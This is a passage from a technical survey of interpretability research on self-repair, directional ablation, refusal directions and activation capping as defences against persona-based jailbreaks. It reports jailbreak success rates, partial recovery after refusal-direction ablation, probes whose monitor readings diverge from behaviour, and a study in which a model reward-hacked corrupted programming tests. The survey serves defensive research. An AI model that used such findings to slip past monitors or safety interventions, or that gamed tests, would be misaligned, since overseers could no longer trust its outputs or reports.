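The claim that 68 of 81 components follow the law is weaker than it sounds, because a component passes the test if its slope differs from zero, even if the line fits poorly. For one important counterweight in Mistral, the line predicted the values at the new doses no better than the component's average did.

A curve also fits better than a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues compared methods of predicting the contributions at ±0.5. After scaling for measurement noise, joining the neighbouring measurements gave a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The curvature is real but slight, and allowing for it changes γ by less than γ's margin of error. The results are therefore evidence against an abrupt switch in these components, but they do not show that the response is exactly linear.

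The linear relationship also holds only within the natural range of the core's activation, between −1 and +1. Beyond full inversion, most responses flatten, and only 10 of the 68 components still respond linearly.

Selection is a more serious limitation. The researchers picked components with legible vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. They would have missed any compensating component that writes no recognisable words. Apart from the name task, they also studied only one kind of verdict, read from a single token. They accept that some other component might have no coupling in the normal model and activate only after an ablation, which they call "genuine gating".

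### Dormant backups

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant components that become active when other components are removed. Measurements on the intact model reveal little about them. The best such measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above another head 67% of the time, compared with 94% for their own ranking. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

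The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests, because a component can be both dormant and in standing opposition. A dormant component contributes nothing in the normal model, so own + γ is about zero, and one in standing opposition has a γ below zero. One Mistral neuron has a fitted own of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so its normal contribution is 0.002 and it looks dormant. Yet according to the fit, it responds to the first small reduction in the core's signal. The backup heads in Gong and colleagues' experiments also contributed more as the researchers removed more of the name movers, but removing whole heads is too coarse to show whether there is a threshold between steps.

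Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat backup behaviour as an interaction, meaning that a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Suppose the right name leads by 3.0 in a normal run and by 2.8 when an experimenter replaces one head's output with its output on another prompt, so the head's measured effect is 0.2. Suppose also that the lead is 0 when the whole model runs on the other prompt, and that restoring only this head's normal output raises it to 1.0. The head's effect is then 1.0, and the interaction is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. They find that such negative interactions cause ordinary measurements to miss the backup heads.

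For the six heads whose outputs they changed gradually, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the change, which again suggests there is no threshold. But the interaction differs from γ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, whereas the derivation above shows that a linear counterweight still produces self-repair. The backup heads must therefore involve something nonlinear. One likely explanation is that the name movers change where these heads attend. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, the strength of the heads' coupling correlated with how well the core's output aligned with their query weights, which help determine where a head attends, but not with how well it aligned with their key or value weights.

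That leaves open whether a later component changes what it writes or the rest of the model uses the same output differently. Kadu and colleagues tested one link in the circuit, between a name mover and an earlier head that helps the name movers avoid the repeated name. When they held the name mover's output fixed, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size in the median run. The earlier head therefore acts here mainly by changing what the name mover writes. They regard the result as exploratory, and this link does not repair a missing name mover.

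### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for the irregularity that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt that repair has a single mechanism. If each random replacement delivers a different dose, even a component with a fixed γ will appear to repair a lot on one token and very little on the next. This could account for some of the irregularity, but nobody has shown that it does. The irregularity appeared on ordinary text, where a token has no partner prompt to define the dose.

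Rescaling by the final normalisation also counts against a single explanation. It explains at most 4.5% of what Ahmad and colleagues measured, and it can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, as happened with many counterweights. But they accept that it matters when an experimenter deletes a component, as in the experiments behind Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. Ordinary ablations therefore involve at least two mechanisms, and standing opposition is a good candidate for much of what rescaling doesn't explain.

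### What this would mean for clamping a direction

These experiments are closer to a safety intervention than removing a whole head is. A neuron writes along one fixed vector, so changing its activation changes the residual stream at that layer along a single direction, though it changes only that neuron's contribution along that direction.

If the account carries over, later layers will undo a fixed fraction of a correction. Suppose a method lowers a projection by 2 and later layers undo 30% of the change, leaving a net reduction of 1.4. A correction of 4 would leave 2.8, and a developer who wanted a net reduction of 2 would need a correction of about 2.9. The developer could measure the fraction with a small correction and use it to predict the effect of a larger one. If later layers instead compensated only for changes above some threshold, a test below that threshold would show no compensation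 and give false reassurance about larger corrections. The model does not search for another route in either case, because its weights are fixed during the forward pass.

The prediction would be least reliable for strong corrections, which push activations outside their natural range. Most of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured flattened there, so the fraction returned might shrink. Capping would cause an offset only on tokens where it changes the activation. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that standing counterweights explain why models partly recover after a refusal direction is ablated.

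Even a clamp that allowed for every counterweight would not change the other term of the law, own. Among the 47 components for which Ahmad and colleagues could estimate this term, the core typically supplied only 39% of the normal contribution. The rest did not depend on the core's signal, so it would remain under the clamp even if nothing compensated.

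## Removing a direction compared with removing the information

A model can keep its behaviour after a directional ablation even when it has no counterweights, because the concept may still be readable from the same activation. In the earlier example h = (y, y), a refitted probe could still read y after the first coordinate was removed, and behaviour depended on which coordinate the later layers used. If those layers instead add the two coordinates, with y = 1 for yes and −1 for no, the ablation reduces the sum from ±2 to ±1. The answer survives at half strength, which an experimenter who measured only the output could mistake for 50% self-repair.

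### The refit test

Jiang applied the refit test to small networks that must keep track of something as they read. In the parity task, the network reads zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it reports how deeply nested the current position is, from 0 to 10. In a third task, it combines permutations of three objects. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task, with four training runs per combination. The five kinds were a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state forward instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks.

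In each network, Jiang fitted a linear probe, ablated its direction, and fitted a new probe at the same layer. For the transformer on the bracket task, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. For Mamba on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

A probe that distinguishes more than two answers uses several directions, up to ten for the eleven possible nesting depths, and these directions span the probe's row space. Removing the whole row space didn't remove the information either, since a probe refitted to what was left recovered its accuracy.

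Ablating one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. The information was still in the activation in both cases, so the results support neither part of the usual interpretation, which would be that the networks need the nesting depth but can do without the parity.

A small effect can also mean that the ablation hardly changed the activation. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Ablating that direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, which is not evidence for or against the model using parity.

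### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for removing everything that a linear probe can read. For a yes-or-no concept, it works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation its projection on the probe's direction.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered activations and remove its direction too.
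4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Iterative nullspace projection takes its name from the nullspace of a probe, which is the set of vectors that the probe scores as zero before any constant is added. The method produces a single matrix that removes all the directions found.

The two groups of activations from the first section illustrate two rounds of this. Their averages differ by (3, 4), and their variances are 1 and 4 along the two axes. If the groups are normally distributed and equally large, the best linear probe, along (3, 1), classifies about 96% of activations correctly. After the first round removes this direction, the averages still differ by (−0.9, 2.7), and a refitted probe classifies 77% correctly. The second round removes the refitted probe's direction, which leaves no dimensions in the plane.

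Removing the difference of averages, (3, 4), would have taken only one step. This makes the two averages equal, and in this example the refitted probe's accuracy falls to 50%. The number of rounds therefore does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word embeddings, where one projection based on averages blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection.

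This matters for refusal and character directions, which researchers usually compute as differences of averages. Jiang ablated probe directions, so those results don't show that a refitted probe would do as well after ablating a difference of averages. But even if the averages match after ablation on the prompts used to find the direction, they may differ on other prompts or at other layers.

Jiang used nullspace projection to test whether the networks need the information at all. Deleting many directions does damage whatever they encode, so the comparison was with random subspaces of the same size. The measure was the relative drop in accuracy,

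(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

On parity and permutations, ablating one direction had almost no effect, but deleting the full set reduced accuracy by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Deleting random subspaces reduced it by at most 0.04. The exception was Mamba on parity, where accuracy fell by 0.46 on average and the drop varied greatly between runs. In one run, a newly trained probe reached 51% accuracy after 23 directions were removed, yet the network lost no accuracy.

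Jiang repeated the parity test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the task. Erasure removed 0.71 and 0.89 of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. A loss of 0.71 would take a model from 98% accuracy to about 64% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Complete erasure might have lowered accuracy further, because the procedure stopped at 256 directions and refitted probes still scored 54% and 64%. The test was less informative on the bracket task, because deleting 256 random directions, a third of the activation space, already removed 0.42 of Pythia's above-chance accuracy.

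The bracket task also shows why evidence from ablating heads does not establish what happens when directions are removed. In the small transformer, all four heads in the first layer attended to the text in nearly the same way, so no single head was necessary. But deleting 32 of the directions found at that layer worsened performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones. Although the network had spare heads, it had no other copy of the information in those directions.

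### What a linear method leaves behind

Nullspace projection removes only the information that linear probes can find. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on embeddings of words associated with men or with women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly before the procedure and was right 49.3% of the time afterwards. A small neural network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time.

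Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they have the same sign. Activations with and without the concept then both average (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two groups, but a network can detect the concept perfectly by multiplying a by b. Later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they could use information in this form. Further training can also create such encodings.

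*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probe with a neural network and uses that network's gradient to decide what to remove from each activation. This extends the method to some nonlinear encodings, but a different network may still find what the first one missed. Jiang cites a similar earlier attempt in which protecting against one nonlinear classifier did not protect against another. A failure to read a concept therefore applies only to the family of probes that was tested.

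### Information the model does not use

Once researchers have made a concept unreadable, the change in behaviour indicates whether the model was using it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides. They removed grammatical properties from its final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

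| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently used part of speech to make its predictions. A probe could also detect where phrases began, with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information made no difference to BERT's predictions. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy dropped sharply, but removing random directions instead lowered it almost as much, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

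The same researchers removed part-of-speech information at earlier layers and fitted probes at later ones. When they removed it at any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points. Later layers may have rebuilt the part of speech from other information about the word, or made a remaining nonlinear encoding linear, and probing those layers doesn't show which happened. Fitting a probe at the layer of the intervention can at least show whether the removal worked on linear encodings.

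A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been told to answer deceptively. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

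Ablating 16 of the features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating shared features then changed 12% of answers, and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

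The probe's score showed the opposite pattern, shifting about five times as much when the researchers ablated the probe-only features as when they ablated the shared ones. An intervention can therefore change a monitor's reading a lot and the model's behaviour very little, or the reverse.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Ablating a single direction can fail to remove information that the model uses, and intervening on a direction can change behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the second problem with activation patching, which replaces an activation's projection on a direction with the projection from another input.

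Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries the input to the output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third unit. If the input is 1 and an experimenter patches along v from a run with input 5, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v had stored the input. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and patching along v transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

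Directional ablation can mislead in the same way. With input 1, ablating v turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the network depended entirely on v.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They searched the neuron activations of one feed-forward layer for a direction that encoded which of the two names came first. Patching along the best direction removed 46.7% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. But part of this direction had no effect on the layer's output, and without that part the patch removed only 13.5%. Replacing all the neurons' activations at once increased the lead by 8%. If the layer had been carrying the information, replacing all its activations should have reduced the lead at least roughly as much as replacing one direction did.

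Makelov and colleagues ran the same search on the residual stream, and the direction they found passed these checks. Patching reduced the lead by 141%, so the wrong name overtook the right one. Removing the part that the name movers don't read left an effect of 128%, and replacing the whole stream gave 124%. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at that token has to pass through it. This is reassuring for safety methods that act on the residual stream, but the evidence comes from only one task.

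Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They consider it a fact about how networks represent information. They point out that the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal, fails the same test. When they remove the part of its direction that the output ignores, patching from 5 into 1 yields 1.8 instead of 5.

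That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining vector, which is shorter than the original. If it is rescaled to length one, as in the usual definition of a patch, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction v then also gives 5, because this network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same direction. The test cannot distinguish the two with or without rescaling, so the objection holds for the small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction in this network artificial and base their argument on the larger models.

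Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so cutting the original name's lead by almost half is a large effect for one component. The dispute over what to call the effect does not change the practical problem. A change in behaviour shows that an intervention can control the output, but not that the model normally uses the chosen direction to produce it.

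### One refusal direction or several

Refusal is the best-studied case in which researchers disagree about how many directions a concept has. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses a request. Removing it made models refuse less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one direction with these effects. Instead of comparing average activations, they searched for suitable directions by optimisation. They describe the result as a cone, the set of all vectors

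r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at or above zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen family, effects across the higher-dimensional cones held up better in larger models.

A model with a single control for refusal can still have a cone of effective directions. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's projection on one direction s in later layers. Adding αr to the residual stream changes that projection by α(r·s), so for positive α, every direction r less than 90 degrees from s pushes the model towards refusal. Ablation requires closer alignment with s, but it can also work along several directions. If an activation lies along s, ablating r removes the fraction (r·s)² of its projection on s. Five perpendicular directions at equal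 angles to s could each remove a fifth, which might be enough to change a decision close to the threshold.

Ablating one direction can also affect another that is perpendicular to it. The projection on the second direction stays the same at the layer of the intervention, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined.

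They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition, though each new one had less effect than those before it. Ablating several together had more effect than ablating one, which they take as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But the same result could occur if several independent signals fed into a single refusal decision, because removing more of those signals would weaken the decision further. They also acknowledge that their search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal, because they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses.

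Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information, and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The main difference was in how the model worded its refusals. For example, one direction produced warnings about harm, and another produced reminders that the model is not human.

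Some of this similarity comes from strong steering. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both kinds of request, which left little room for the directions to differ. But the trade-off was broadly the same at weaker strengths.

A shared component would explain both the different directions and the similar effects. Suppose each category's direction is

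rᵢ = 0.71s + 0.71uᵢ,

where s is common to all of them and the uᵢ are perpendicular to s and to each other. The cosine between any two directions is then about 0.5, as observed. Steering by α along any of them moves the shared component by the same 0.71α, while the uᵢ can affect the wording. Ablating one direction removes only half of the projection on s, so it need not affect refusals in other categories much. Joad and colleagues did find that most directions from a single category transferred poorly under ablation, while a direction computed from all the categories together had a broad effect. Their analysis with sparse autoencoders also found a core of features shared across categories and a longer list of features specific to a few.

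Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, more directly separate the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. They compared requests for harmful content with requests for Gemma-2-9B-IT to reveal its own instructions. The model already refused both, and the directions distinguishing each from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. When they added a harmful-content direction during requests to reveal its instructions, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it used about four times as many words and phrases about danger and harm. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect.

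They go further and argue that the two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms. At a middle layer, ablating features aligned with one direction mainly affected refusals of the matching kind, and the effects developed differently across layers. But this evidence comes from only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, and at a later layer, ablating the harmful-content features affected both kinds of refusal. The same pattern could arise if the model recognises the two kinds of request separately but refuses them through a shared mechanism.

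## Steering and capping at a limited band of layers

Defences that have to leave ordinary answers intact often steer or cap the residual stream at only a few layers, so later layers might undo the intervention. Activation capping, which one group of researchers used to keep chat models in their normal assistant character, is one example.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a chat model's default character from the other characters it can play. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. They asked each question under five versions of the role's instructions, which gave 1,200 answers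 per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as itself, with a neutral instruction or none.

Another model judged how fully each answer was in character. For every role with enough convincing answers, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of those answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages, scaled here to length one:

v ∝ (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean over the roles).

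They computed it separately at each layer. A high projection means the activation resembles those of the default character, and a low projection means it resembles those of a played role.

Lu and colleagues found a similar direction using the role vectors alone. The direction along which these vectors varied most had a cosine with the axis above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. But it took 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation among roles, so an intervention on the axis leaves many differences between characters untouched.

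To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they used persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play someone who would willingly help with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of such requests without a jailbreak, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. Adding the axis to the residual stream at a single middle layer significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

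### Activation capping

Steering shifts every token by the same amount, even where the model is already in character. Activation capping adds only what is missing:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, written h·v in earlier formulas, and τ is the threshold. Although the formula is called a cap, it sets a minimum of τ on the projection. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 = 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 = −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection becomes 5.

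To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 answers, in and out of role, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced preventing harmful answers with preserving ability. They note that the default assistant's average projection is also close to the 25th percentile, so the cap probably nudges many ordinary answers as well as those that have drifted out of character.

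Among capped bands of different positions and widths, the best were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Capping these bands at every token cut harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%. Scores held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a 60% cut, a jailbreak that had worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time.

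A capped model can stay in the role it is given. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the cap on, Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

### Why needing several layers does not prove repair

Lu and colleagues say they had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects, but they report no figures for a single layer. The narrowest bands they compared covered four layers in Qwen and eight in Llama. Their remark could be taken as evidence of self-repair, with later layers cancelling a single cap much as later components make up for an ablated head, but a single cap can also have too little effect without any repair.

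Suppose the threshold is 5 and the projection at the capped layer is 2. Each of the next four layers writes −1 along the axis, perhaps because it picks up the role from the prompt and adds to it. This ordinary accumulation happens with or without a cap. We can compare three runs: one without a cap, one with a cap at the first of these five layers only, and one with the same cap in a model where each later layer also cancels 40% of the remaining correction.

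| Position | No cap | One cap, no repair | One cap, 40% cancelled per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the capped layer | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| One layer later | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Two layers later | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Three layers later | −1 | 2 | −0.35 |
| Four layers later | −2 | 1 | −1.61 |

Both capped runs end well below 5, so a developer who looked only at them would conclude in either case that capping one layer was not enough. The two runs differ in how far they end from the uncapped run. Without repair, the full correction of 3 remains at the end. With repair, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1.8, 1.08, 0.65 and finally 0.39, and the projection ends at about −1.6, close to its value without a cap. A counterweight of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe would produce a shrinking gap like this. A shrinking gap between capped and uncapped runs is therefore the sign of repair, and the need to cap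 more layers is not enough to establish it.

Capping all five layers would bring the final projection to 5 with or without repair, but the four later caps would have to add more with repair. Without repair, each of them adds 1, just enough to offset that layer's ordinary writing. With repair, they add 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, because every layer also cancels 40% of a growing total. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) makes the general point that one has to account for an intervention at one layer before intervening at the next. Capping does this automatically because it responds to the current projection, whereas steering by a fixed amount adds the full amount at every layer.

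The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that any repair near the output is much weaker than in this example. Ten uncapped layers follow the capped band in Qwen and eight in Llama. If each layer cancelled 40% of the remaining correction, less than 2% would be left along the axis at the output, which is hard to reconcile with a 60% cut in harmful answers. If each cancelled 5%, about 60% would remain in Qwen and 66% in Llama. This estimate is rough because a correction could also change the answer by influencing other directions before later layers cancelled it.

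The steering experiment also shows that later layers do not remove everything an intervention adds. Adding the axis at one middle layer reduced harmful answers, even though half the network came after it. Steering may work better than capping at a single layer simply because it can change the activations more. A cap never raises a projection above the threshold, whereas an experimenter can increase the size of a steering vector until the model's output degrades.

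### How to tell the explanations apart

A correction can also seem to fade because the axis changes from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions for the same concept at different depths, in models of 28 to 34 layers. Most directions changed so much that those from distant layers were almost perpendicular, but a persona-based direction kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. The Assistant Axis may be similarly stable, but even with a cosine of 0.45, a surviving correction of 3 would measure only 1.35 along the later layer's axis.

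Normalisation can also weaken a correction. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, and the stream usually gets longer with depth, growing exponentially in every model that *Angular Steering* (2025) tested. A correction of length 3 is 10% of a stream of length 30 but 5% of a stream of length 60, so its influence on what later layers read would halve even if no layer counteracted it.

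The growth in the residual stream's length across layers also distorts raw projections. In a 28-layer model examined in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the average projection on a trait direction rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27. As a fraction of the stream's length, it was 0.42 at both layers 16 and 24. A cap can avoid this distortion by setting its threshold on the cosine between the activation and the direction, which does not depend on length. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a cap of this kind, with a separate threshold for each layer.

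To separate these explanations, one could take a fixed piece of text and run the model over it twice, once with a cap at a single layer and once without. Because the text is the same, any difference arises within the forward pass and not from the model having written something else. The experimenter would then record the difference at every later layer, on the tokens where the cap acted. If only one explanation were at work, the measurements would look like this:

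| Explanation | Gap along the capped layer's axis | Gap along each later layer's axis | Gap along the capped layer's axis, relative to stream length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Ordinary accumulation | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Axes that differ by layer | Constant | Shrinks | Constant |
| Growth and normalisation | Constant | Constant | Shrinks |

In a real model, several of these would happen together, so the first column matters most. If the gap shrinks in that column, later layers have added output that opposes the correction.

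The uncapped run is necessary because projections can decrease in later layers without any intervention. In the *Angular Steering* experiments, the projection on the refusal direction peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined slightly. Someone who intervened at the peak and looked only at the steered run could mistake that decline for rewriting by later layers.

No published study appears to have measured this gap for activation capping. Lu and colleagues plot projections for conversations with and without the cap, but only at the middle layer, well before the capped band. A layer receives no input from later layers, so the cap can affect the middle layer only through the text the model has already written. The higher projections in capped conversations therefore show that the model wrote more assistant-like text, but they don't measure what the last 10 or 8 layers did to the correction.

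### Following a steered signal through later layers

The closest measurement is of steering, in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening they were. They fitted linear probes that predicted these ratings from the residual stream, then tried to change the ratings by adding a probe's weights to the stream. Steering at one layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the effect of steering layer 8 was clear at first but disappeared within a few layers. Steering layers 7 to 14 together had an effect that lasted to the output.

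Bigelow and colleagues attribute the loss to self-repair. Repair would produce this pattern, and Lu and colleagues found something similar with capping. But each later probe measures its own direction. If the model represents happiness along a different direction a few layers on, the added vector could remain in the residual stream while the later probes stopped detecting it. Using a probe's weights as the added vector makes this more likely, since they can be a poor choice for steering. Steering at eight layers also adds eight vectors, the last of them nearer the output, so its success does not show what happened to the first.

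Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, ran a similar test on diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. They found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, internally represent how much of the text is already filled in. At each layer, they trained a small neural network to read this quantity. At layer 6 of LLaDA's 32, they subtracted the average activation for the current stage and added the average for another stage. They then compared each later layer's readings with and without this change.

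The gap shrank until the readings were almost identical in the final layers. Only extreme targets, such as text with no masks left, produced a lasting difference. Steering LLaDA's early layers therefore usually affected its predictions little more than random vectors did, whereas steering at layer 29 raised or lowered the model's confidence as expected.

This experiment is set up like the capping test, but the masks stay in the input, so later layers can recompute how many remain. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute the quantity several times. The added vector might then persist in the stream while later layers use a newer value. In a safety method, this would be as harmful as cancellation. A jailbreak prompt also stays in the context, and capping one direction leaves other traces of the role from which later layers could reconstruct it.

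*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) tracked how steering changed the residual stream itself, rather than a probe's reading of it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors at most layers raised accuracy. For each vector, they subtracted the unsteered residual stream from the steered one at every later layer and examined the direction of the difference.

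At the next layer in Qwen, the differences on individual tokens had cosines of at least 0.8 with their average. This alignment weakened with depth but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the output. So the change drifted as it passed through the network but kept a common direction across tokens. However, its cosine with the vectors trained for the later layers quickly dropped to near zero.

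If Sinii and colleagues had looked for surviving steering only along those later vectors, they would have found almost none, even though it was still improving the answers. The fading that Bigelow and colleagues observed could have the same explanation. Cosines ignore size, so the results don't show how much of each added vector survived.

These experiments make it likely that a model's later readings of a concept often recover from a modest push in an early layer. They do not show that later layers cancel the push along its original direction. They are also less relevant to capping as Lu and colleagues used it, because their bands begin about 70% of the way through the network, which leaves fewer layers to recompute anything.

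### When one layer is enough

The effect of steering often depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, steering at the same strength induced a trait in 1, 4 and 6 of 300 answers at layers 8, 14 and 16, but in 225 at layer 24 of 28. This could happen because later layers undo the change, or because the direction becomes relevant to the output only late in the network. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also found that later layers' sensitivity to changes is concentrated in a few directions, which vary with the context. A correction along an insensitive direction could pass through these layers intact and still have no effect. Adding corrections at more layers might help only because one of them reaches a layer where the direction matters.

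Capping a single layer can work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing special answers for the faulty cases. The model cheated 27% of the time. Capping its activations at layer 35 alone reduced this to 3% or lower without significantly hurting performance on the original, uncorrupted problems. The more than two dozen layers after layer 35 may have weakened the correction, but they did not stop it from working.

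Meek and colleagues capped two vectors. They computed one as a difference of averages and optimised the other with the cap in place. The gradients used in the optimisation passed through all the later layers, so training could favour a direction whose effect survives those layers. The difference of averages did not have this advantage, but capping it also worked well.

Their cap sets a maximum on the projection along a direction associated with cheating, whereas the cap used by Lu and colleagues sets a minimum, which they call a "floor". Floors generally worked less well, but they used them only with another vector, which pushed the model towards mentioning written rules against cheating, so the difference may be due to the vector. Preventing cheating may also take less intervention than holding a character steady through a whole conversation, because the projection on the cheating direction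 was particularly volatile before the model cheated, and trimming a few peaks may be enough to change a decision. The evidence comes from one model and mainly one set of tasks, but it shows that capping does not always need several layers.

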